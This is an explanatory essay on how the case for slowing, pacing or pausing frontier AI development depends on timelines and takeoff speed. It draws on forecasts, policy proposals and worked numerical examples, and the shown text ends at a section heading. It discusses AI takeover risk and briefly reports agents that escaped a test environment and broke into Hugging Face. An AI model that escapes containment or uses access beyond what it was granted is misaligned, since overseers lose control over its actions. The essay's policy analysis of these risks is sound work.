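# How the value of slowing or pausing AI development depends on timelines

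## What timelines, pacing and pausing mean

An AI timeline is the length of time from now until artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of AI researchers. Proposals to slow or pause AI development are meant to lengthen that time. Supporters want the extra time for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), for security, and for public decisions about a technology that could escape human control. Critics reply that a slowdown would postpone medical and economic benefits, and that rivals might not slow down too. What a slowdown could achieve also depends on timelines, and people disagree about those. Some expect AI to transform the world within a year or two, while others expect it to take a decade or several decades.

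The question became practical in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in essays in September and November. The news that Anthropic had delayed training its next model came with the November essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

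### Timelines and their milestones

A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning that he thinks it as likely to come before that year as after it. He defines transformative AI as AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by being able to take over the world if it were misaligned. Ord also cites a median of 2030 from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one of 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. But Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Erdil was forecasting the full automation of remote work. Because the milestones differ, the gaps between the dates are a poor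 measure of how much the three disagree.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that do every task better could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people respond to the question.

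Not all milestones are capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until someone develops a given system, the time until that system has some effect in the physical world, and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the actual deadline for a slowdown, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

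The full automation of AI research is a more workable marker, because after that point AI systems may set the pace of progress themselves. A timeline to it is short if it is up to about three years, medium if it is three to ten years, and long if it is more than ten. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years. An argument from 2018 about short timelines may therefore be about what people now call long ones.

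Careful forecasters give a range of dates. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on his milestone arriving by then, and a 10% chance on it taking more than 25 years. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Anyone with beliefs like these has to plan for several timelines and weigh each by its probability and its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that timeline turned out to be the true one. Someone who gives short timelines a one-in-five chance might still aim most of their work at them if they thought it would do far more good there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes that work aimed at short timelines has this advantage.

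Forecasts are usually conditional, too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 post by the AI Futures Project. They now think AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their date is therefore a baseline for measuring the delay that a policy would cause, not a forecast of whether governments or companies will adopt such a policy.

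### Takeoff speed

The timeline covers only the period until AI automates much of AI research. Takeoff is the period from then until AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything, and it may last months or many years. Superintelligence, which comes after takeoff, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes degrees of it, from mundane jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Better AI researchers choose better experiments and get more out of each, but new ideas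 also grow harder to find, and experiments need computing power that better researchers can't supply. If the gains from better researchers outweigh these obstacles, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive.

People who agree on the timeline can still disagree about takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, vastly superhuman AI follows within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries arrive soon afterwards. The slow view has the same feedback loop, but it also depends on robots and factories, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of AI risk expect no takeoff at all, with AI modestly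 speeding up research or only keeping it from stagnating. All three views start from the same date, but slowing down is more appealing if takeoff is fast, because an extra year or two lets society absorb the technology of 2100 before it has to face that of 2200. If there is no takeoff, the same delay mostly holds up useful tools.

Timeline and takeoff speed combine in four ways. On a short timeline with a fast takeoff, superintelligence might follow automated research within months, while governments, companies and safety methods are roughly what they are today. On a short timeline with a slow takeoff, research is automated just as early, but there are years to study very capable systems before anything stronger exists. A long timeline with a slow takeoff gives time both before and after research is automated. A long timeline with a fast takeoff gives decades to prepare, followed by a few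 months of upheaval. Much of that preparation would be guesswork, because the dangerous systems would not exist yet.

Forecasters commonly expect long timelines and slow takeoff to go together, because both could result from improvements in AI being hard to find. That difficulty would delay automated research and then slow the automated researchers too. The AI Futures Project's simulations show this pattern. In 17% of all runs, progress after full automation sped up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier forecast, where each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. This measure counts only gains in the AI's judgement about which research to do. Among runs in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. But the modellers built some of that correlation into the simulations themselves, so the figures partly reflect their opinion.

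Long timelines are usually paired with slow takeoff, but in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suggests that takeoff after a long timeline might be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. The same worry about a "compute overhang" led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to write in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest combination. A pause that stopped training but left the chip factories running would lengthen the timeline while adding to the stock of chips, so some of the months gained before takeoff might be lost during it.

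### Pacing, pauses and moratoria

"Slowing down" covers measures that differ in whether work stops, and in what starts it again.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models) improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One example is a waiting period, a rule that a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later models for a set number of days. Amodei's second essay suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. During that time, the company could still sell access to the new model and continue research with its older ones.

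A pause stops work on frontier capabilities, with the expectation that the work will resume. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, as a stopgap, the US government forbid improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones, until it has rules under which training can resume. The government could do this by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside users.

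A moratorium lasts until someone decides to lift it, whereas a pause expires if nobody acts. A pause therefore has to come at the right moment, while a moratorium needs someone able to judge when it is safe to lift. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk.

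That draft treaty is also a coordinated slowdown, meaning any pacing or pausing that rival companies or countries agree on. Such an agreement can let some AI development continue. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, but AI research continues in public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

The distinction between pausing and pacing is less clear in real cases. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes this delay as a pause. But the company continued its other research, which makes the delay a form of pacing. In the essay announcing it, Amodei rejects pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

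### Risk removed, months gained and cost

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much risk a month of delay removes, how many months of delay people can get, and how large the downsides of that delay are. People often argue for an estimate of one of these quantities and simply assume the other two.

How much risk a month's delay removes depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. For example, criminals might use it to attack hospitals. Holding AI at that level does not shorten the exposure, and may prolong it, unless people use the time to build defences. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, which might have aims that nobody detected in testing. Delaying the step helps if researchers can do something useful with the time. Amodei thinks that in 2023 they could not have,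 because they could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, but that an extra year or two of alignment work today could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the year or two that Amodei hopes for would still leave much of the danger.

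A company or country that slows down alone can delay by roughly the length of its lead over its closest rival before it is overtaken. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To delay longer without falling behind, the leader has to bring the rival into an agreement or slow the rival as well.

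A measure can last longer than the delay it causes, so it is easy to overcount these months. Lifland's group put Anthropic's six-week postponement into its model and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The most direct drawback of slowing or pausing AI is that its benefits also come later. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A delay of months would determine whether some patients survive. A front-runner that slows down also loses some of its lead. Advocates of caution may lose credibility too. Ord cautions that people who warned of early transformative AI may look discredited if years go by without it, and supporters of a pause that seemed to come too soon could find it harder to win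 a second one.

A long timeline can make more months of delay attainable while reducing the risk that each month removes. Suppose that full automation of AI research is fifteen years away. Governments would have time to negotiate and to build the means of checking compliance. Ord thinks that by 2035 double-digit unemployment could have made public feeling about AI very strong, which might make it possible to pass laws that no legislature would pass now. But a month of delay taken today would remove less risk, because the systems that matter would not exist yet for anyone to study. To use invented numbers, if each month removes half a percentage point of catastrophic risk on a short timeline and four months are available, the slowdown removes two points. If each month removes only a tenth of a point on a long timeline but sixty are available, it removes six points and postpones the benefits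 fifteen times as long. Sixty months may not be available, however. Ord also thinks that by 2035 US export controls may have backfired and helped China get ahead in chips, in which case the United States might have no lead left to use for a slowdown.

Nobody can observe any of the three quantities directly, so researchers rely on several kinds of evidence. They use strategic arguments to identify what a month of delay would be good for on each timeline, and mathematical models to study when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. They estimate how close the dangerous steps are from forecasts, trends, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Evidence about how many months of delay are attainable comes from simulations of particular pacing rules, models of how rival countries would respond, and the record of what happened when people tried to hold back earlier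 technologies.

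## Strategic arguments for restraint on long and on short timelines

According to one strategic argument, efforts to restrain AI do the most good if timelines are long, because treaties, verification, institutions and public support take years to build. During those years, job losses and accidents may lead voters and leaders to accept limits they would refuse today. Takeoff is also likely to be slower if timelines are long, which would give governments time to notice a problem and act. Toby Ord has made the fullest case for this view, although he illustrates it with 2035, which is a medium timeline. These premises are mostly about how many months of delay people could achieve. Critics tend to ask how much risk those months would remove, and whether timelines are long enough for the argument to apply.

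### Restraint that takes years to build

In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists kinds of work that produce results only after several years, such as founding a research field, building a movement or climbing the ranks of a government. Transformative AI could arrive first, but Ord puts the chance of that happening within five years at about 1 in 5, so he reckons a five-year project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he allows that the loss might be as high as 50%. A project that would do ten times as much good as any quick alternative would still be well ahead after losing half its value. Ord concedes that quick work has one advantage, since AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later and each extra person therefore counts for more. He guesses that people whose best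 option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.

Verification, or checking that each party is keeping to an agreement, may take years to work out. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see the damage. Ord told Wiblin that people come up with such ideas only after long thought, whereas many of those who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. He suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or the destruction of matching numbers of chips on both sides. The comparison is limited because spy planes can see a bomber on a runway but not a chip in a warehouse, and Ord notes that nobody knows exactly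 how many chips have been smuggled into China. Even so, the bomber example is a fair reason not to judge the prospects of a treaty in 2035 by the verification methods available in 2026.

Ord would like a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because society would have to find a compelling case for development before it resumed. He hasn't settled what the moratorium should forbid. It might set a ceiling on capabilities, limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or cap the gains allowed in a year, which would be a form of pacing. He would want most of the world to have considered the matter seriously before anyone lifted the moratorium, and he thinks superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Since that test applies only to lifting the moratorium, a government could impose one quickly and hold the debate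 afterwards, although it would need longer to find a way to check that other countries were complying.

Some observers think politics can move faster than all this assumes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, concede that the prospects for federal legislation look grim if only a few months remain, but they expect more from the states. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor called for giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect promised to work on it with the legislature from January. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks some people have given up on legislation and treaties too soon, and that relying on companies to pace themselves is "a terrible plan".

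However, California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A measure meant to work within 6 to 12 months must therefore pass as an urgency bill with a two-thirds vote, be included in the budget, or rely on an executive order or emergency powers. In September, five lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California urged the leading AI companies to act immediately because AI would probably advance faster than government could respond (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). A fast California law could slow the companies under the state's authority, but it would not slow China. An American slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead would still need an agreement, and nobody has shown how to reach a verified one within months.

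### Harms that change minds

At present, people have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous. Ord expects that nearer the threshold they will only need to look at what existing systems can do. He told Wiblin that once national leaders believe their own families and countries are in danger, self-preservation may motivate them more than any sophisticated argument about extinction. This is a large part of why he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, even if a deal on recursive self-improvement is harder to get now. He also thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters.

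The unemployment might come too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than four years to get from AI able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He expects the earlier kind of AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives while many people still have jobs that existing AI could do. The gap would presumably be longer if improvements in AI were hard to find. Ord's point about jobs is therefore strongest on long timelines with a slow takeoff, and it may not help at all on short timelines.

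Accidents might also fail to give a useful warning. Ord observes that people used weak cars and guns before powerful ones, and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in one year, society might skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise have led to regulation.

Yet short timelines have already brought one such failure. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The statistician Nate Silver, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, predicts with medium confidence that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would rapidly change which policies people are willing to consider. So Ord's mechanism can work within months, but it needs an accident large enough to alarm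 people and small enough to recover from. A treaty would presumably require something worse than the Hugging Face break-in, or a series of incidents over several years, which only a longer timeline would allow.

### Slower takeoff and a society that prepares

Long timelines and slow takeoff tend to go together, partly because AI can speed up its own development through different channels. In its research note on leverage, Forethought distinguishes improvements in software, chip design and chip production. Software is the quickest of these to improve and the most likely to be automated early. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would therefore run mostly on software and could be very fast, while a later one would depend more on factories. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more time to use capable AI systems that are still under human control, both to work out what is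 happening and to restrain stronger systems.

But these same advantages suggest that long timelines need less deliberate restraint, because governments, charities and companies that have had a decade or two to prepare may already have dealt with much of the danger. The note acknowledges that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines, which leaves less of it for any one effort to remove. As an invented example, suppose a slowdown would eliminate a quarter of the takeover risk on any timeline. If that risk is 40% on a short timeline and 12% on a long one, the slowdown removes ten percentage points in the first case and three in the second.

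In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, names three things that safe development depends on: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be; and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. People who object that society will prepare anyway are betting that safety progress and risk evaluation will improve enough for restraint to be rarely needed. That may be right on a twenty-year timeline, but on a two-year timeline safety methods and risk assessments will be close to what they are today, so safety will depend more on restraint.

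Restraint is also harder to exercise then. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. In a comment published with the statement, one person asks for such tools "before we need them". People can build the capacity for restraint years before they use it, which is a good answer to anyone who says that long timelines call for no action now. But by itself, this supports preparing for a slowdown, not slowing down today.

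### What a later date might be worth

Forethought's note also tries to quantify the difference that timelines make by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first, and there are no binding international agreements on transformative AI. In the 2035 world, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI like today's, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current leaders, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 world, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the intelligence explosion.

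The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact is the reduction in the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value the future would have without one. Trajectory impact is an improvement in that value, such as the gain from preventing an AI-enabled coup, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves less in a world that is likely to go badly for other reasons, so the timeline with the most takeover risk to remove is not necessarily the one where reducing that risk does the most good.

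The note estimates the value of a future without takeover by assuming that nearly all of it depends on reaching an outcome close to the best possible. Several things could prevent that. Fewer than 20 people might gain control of almost all the world's resources. There might be a great war, an engineered pandemic or another catastrophe. The people who hold power might have values that no amount of reflection would correct. Or people might start with good values but reason their way to bad conclusions, or fail to strike bargains with those who want something else. Mia and Will separately estimated the probability of avoiding each of these, given that the world had avoided the previous ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives the estimated value.

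| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
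| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will disagree widely about the absolute values, but both rate 2035 highest. Forethought divides their 2035 figures by their 2027 figures, which gives ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, and so estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. Dividing the 2035 figures by the 2045 figures gives 1.93 and 1.58, or "55-90%" more than on long timelines. Mia's 2045 figure seems to contain an error, though. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, which would make the 2035 future worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93%.

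The peak in the middle comes partly from Mia's guesses about who would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everybody else. In the 2027 world, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining one and a 22% risk that a small group would then seize control, which together make a danger of about 19%. China's 10% chance, with a 50% risk of the same outcome, adds 5 percentage points. In the 2045 world, the danger from the United States falls to about 2 points, while the danger from China grows to 25. Longer timelines make a coup in the United States less likely and Chinese dominance more likely, and by 2045 the increase has offset the decrease.

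If these estimates are even roughly right, a delay can be too long. If the chance of avoiding AI takeover on a 2035 timeline is 70%, the 2045 world would have to be at least 1.6 times as likely to avoid takeover to make up for its lower value. That is impossible, because 1.6 times 70% is more than 100%. Only someone who puts the takeover risk on a 2035 timeline above roughly 40% could prefer to wait for 2045.

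The 30 to 50%, however, comes from comparing worlds in which AI proves easy to improve with worlds in which it proves hard, so it doesn't measure the benefit of an eight-year pause. A deliberate delay wouldn't make AI any harder to improve. Takeoff after an eight-year pause might be as fast as it would have been in 2027, or faster if chips had accumulated in the meantime. A pause by the United States alone would probably give China the lead sooner than in the note's scenarios, while an agreement that held back both countries might leave their relative positions much as they are. A long delay could also change the kind of AI that people build. Mia and Will mention that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, and nobody knows whether their successors will share that advantage. They also write that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another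 day, could easily have ranked short timelines first.

Takeover impact depends on both the value of the future and how much risk a person or group can remove on each timeline. Longer timelines help with risk reduction because money and expertise compound. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which does much of the work on AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that would multiply its resources by between two and six. But many safety researchers now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and they could lose those ties if governments or Chinese developers took over frontier AI development. Forethought concludes that people who can start work on takeover risk now should focus on timelines near the short end of a range of 2 to 10 years, and funders on timelines near the long end. Work on trajectory impact suits timelines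 of more than ten years. By the same reasoning, persuading a company's leaders to slow down suits short timelines, and funding a decade of research on treaty verification suits medium ones.

### The case for a pause within months

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most people should stop making long plans. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down, and expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He argues that in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, the world avoids catastrophe only through aggressive pacing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks most people without technical skills working on AI safety are pursuing plans that can't produce results in that time, and that they should instead press AI companies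 to slow down without waiting for government, or lobby California. He would turn to Congress and the president only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happened within six months.

Jurkovic also advises technical researchers outside the companies to measure AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power, because any pause would rely on those measurements. They should also investigate incidents inside the companies to establish how large the risk is. This work keeps much of its value if the forecast is wrong, since a slowdown in 2035 would need it too.

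Jurkovic's earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2026 he revised this to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the world less in 2025 than he had predicted. In November he returned to about the end of 2027, mainly because of a report by the evaluation group METR on AI research at Anthropic. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a five-year project can't survive if its staff abandon it whenever the median moves two years closer. The median alone is also a poor guide, because the value of a five-year project depends on the probability that AGI is more than five years away.

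Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of AI takeover in that period nearer to 10% than to 1%. He expects that companies will at some point lose control of their systems during a fast takeoff and need to slow down, which may be very hard by then. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen. The company would then face a rival with the same system and could no longer hold back.

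On this argument, the main purpose of pausing today is to make it possible to slow down later, when each month of slowdown may remove much more risk. The argument depends less on a precise forecast than Jurkovic's does, because good security would be useful before an intelligence explosion in either 2027 or 2035. But on a longer timeline, companies could improve their security without stopping research, so the case for a pause rather than heavy spending on security still depends on timelines being short.

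Accounts differ on when such a pause could end. Patel's introduction mentions only security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a pause that lasts until both security and alignment are ready. The difference matters because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Security may be slow too. The forum post *We're not ready*, from an earlier round of this debate, warned that it "won't be a quick fix". The leading company's advantage over its rivals is a matter of months, so if the work takes longer than that, the rivals have to pause as well.

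Ord told Wiblin that he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thinks governments pay far too little attention to such possibilities. He compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it has one year, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it has ten. For AI, he objects to advice that everyone should bet on the same timeline. He recommends that different people specialise in different timelines, and that those who can achieve something now continue to do so.

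A November debate suggests that people who disagree about timelines can still agree on policy. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought their own estimate was high enough that a serious plan was needed, and both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if superintelligence would require a treaty.

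### A slow treaty or a quick company measure

The choice between slow and quick work depends on timelines, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a five-year effort to get a treaty has a 20% chance of success, and the treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The effort reduces expected risk by 2 points if there is enough time to finish it, and by nothing if there isn't. A company-level measure available now has a 50% chance of being adopted and would cut the risk by 1 point, so it reduces expected risk by half a point whatever the timeline. If *p* is the chance that more than five years remain, the treaty effort reduces expected risk by 2*p* points, which is more than the company measure does when *p* is above 25%.

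The threshold is low. Ord gives about an 80% chance of having more than five years, so for him the treaty effort is worth 1.6 points and is clearly the better choice. Kokotajlo, in a forecast that Ord cites, gave a 37% chance that AI matching top human experts would arrive only after the next presidential term, which ends in January 2033. The treaty effort was the better choice by that forecast too. Forecast timelines have shortened a good deal since then. Someone who now gives only a 10% chance of having more than five years should prefer the company measure, which is worth half a point, to the treaty effort, which is worth 0.2.

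The example assumes that the company measure does equal good on every timeline, but a rule designed for the models of 2026 might be useless by 2035. If the measure helps only when five years or less remain, it is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and the threshold for the treaty falls to 20%. The example also assumes that removing a point of risk is equally valuable whenever it happens. If the future is worth 30 to 50% more on a medium timeline, as Forethought estimates, the threshold falls further to about 15%. For someone who expects a long timeline, Forethought's figures would raise the threshold again.

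Other omissions favour quick work. The 20% chance of a treaty may be much too high. If it were 5%, the treaty effort would at best be as valuable as the quick work, and only if it were certain that more than five years remained. The example also ignores the downsides of both options, and a treaty that delays AI by a decade would postpone far more benefit than a measure at one company. The right choice also depends on who is choosing. A diplomat and an engineer at an AI company have different chances of success at each task, so they can rightly choose differently even if they use the same forecast.

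The most serious omission is the effect the two efforts have on each other. If the company measure delays AI, five years are more likely to remain. Every five percentage points it adds to *p* are worth another tenth of a point through the treaty. The measure might also change the treaty's chance of success, by setting a useful precedent or by convincing voters that the problem is under control. Much of the disagreement about early pauses is about whether that effect is positive or negative.

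### Pausing early and pausing again

Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The main purpose of the pause in this plan is to secure an agreement, so its value depends mostly on how China would respond, and much less on what alignment researchers could learn in the meantime.

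A company could make a similar opening move. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers and income. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

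Critics of early action fear that it would use up the support needed later. Patel subtitled the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". A public that doesn't see the danger may accept only a weak measure. *We're not ready* predicted that calls for an immediate pause might produce a partial one, with rules in only some countries, or a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips. Such a pause could achieve little and discredit its supporters. Progress might also catch up once a temporary slowdown ended, as a contributor to the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out. Powerful AI would still arrive later, but the critical period just before it would be shorter. Researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones during that period, so the pause would add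 less useful months at the expense of more useful ones.

Others worry that nobody could restart AI development after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress now depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds the fear of never restarting strange, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and she considers stopping too little far worse than stopping too much. The momentum argument applies more strongly to a broad halt that cuts off revenue than to a pause like Irving's, in which the company keeps selling and improving its products. Ord thinks a long moratorium might get easier to maintain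 as it becomes normal and discourages speculative investment, but he admits that it could instead provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race.

Whether to pause early also depends on when the danger begins. A forum comment that opens with the claim *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* lists several assumptions that bear on the choice, including this one. If AI systems become dangerous before they speed up research much, an early pause is essential, but the commenter thinks current evidence mostly rules out that scenario. The comment also lists the claim that pausing indefinitely will be easy once everyone realises that AI is imminently dangerous, roughly as with nuclear weapons. If that is true, there is little reason to use up support on a pause before then. The best reply is Christiano's argument that companies that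 see the danger and want to stop may be unable to, because others will have stolen their models.

This dispute matters more on long timelines. With fifteen years to go, supporters of restraint can choose between pausing now and pausing in ten years, and they have good reason to save public support for a time when systems are more dangerous and more informative to study. If only one year remains, takeoff could begin while they wait for a better moment. Using up public support is then a minor concern, because there may be no chance to pause later.

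## Forecasts and trends that bear on how long it will take

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers during 2027. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects no superintelligence for at least eight years. These forecasts differ because they concern different milestones, and because the forecasters disagree about whether recent trends will hold and what they will lead to if they do. Toby Ord gives five reasons why transformative AI might take longer than recent progress suggests, and results from late 2026 count against some of them much more than others.

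### Mode, median and tail

Timeline forecasts are easy to misread because their distributions are lopsided. A milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive very late or never, so the probability is concentrated in the next several years and then declines slowly. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have arrived, and it is later than the mode in a distribution of this shape. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

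Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as reported in Ord's essay for Forethought, has its mode in 2028, its median in 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. The early end, median and late end are about 1, 4 and 25 years from 2026. In Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, they are 3, 12 and 100 years away. In both forecasts, the median is four times as far away as the early end, and the late end is six to eight times as far away as the median. Ord remarks that people tend to treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Someone who hears "2030" and thinks of 2029 to 2031 misses most of what Kokotajlo believes.

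Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the milestone arrives before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for anything later. If the current term ends without it, the chance that it arrives in the next one is 35 out of the remaining 72, or just under half. If that term passes too, the chance for the following term is 13 out of 37, or about a third. The chance per term therefore rises and then falls, and anyone who holds this forecast should see the milestone as less imminent with each year of the 2030s that passes without it. The early part of the forecast matters most for a slowdown. By these figures, a measure that takes until January 2029 to set up has a 28% chance of coming too late, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

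Ord accepts both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that it will more likely take ten or twenty years than just a few. Two people with the same probability distribution over timelines can sound as if they disagree if one mentions only the first point and the other only the second.

### How many benchmarks are left

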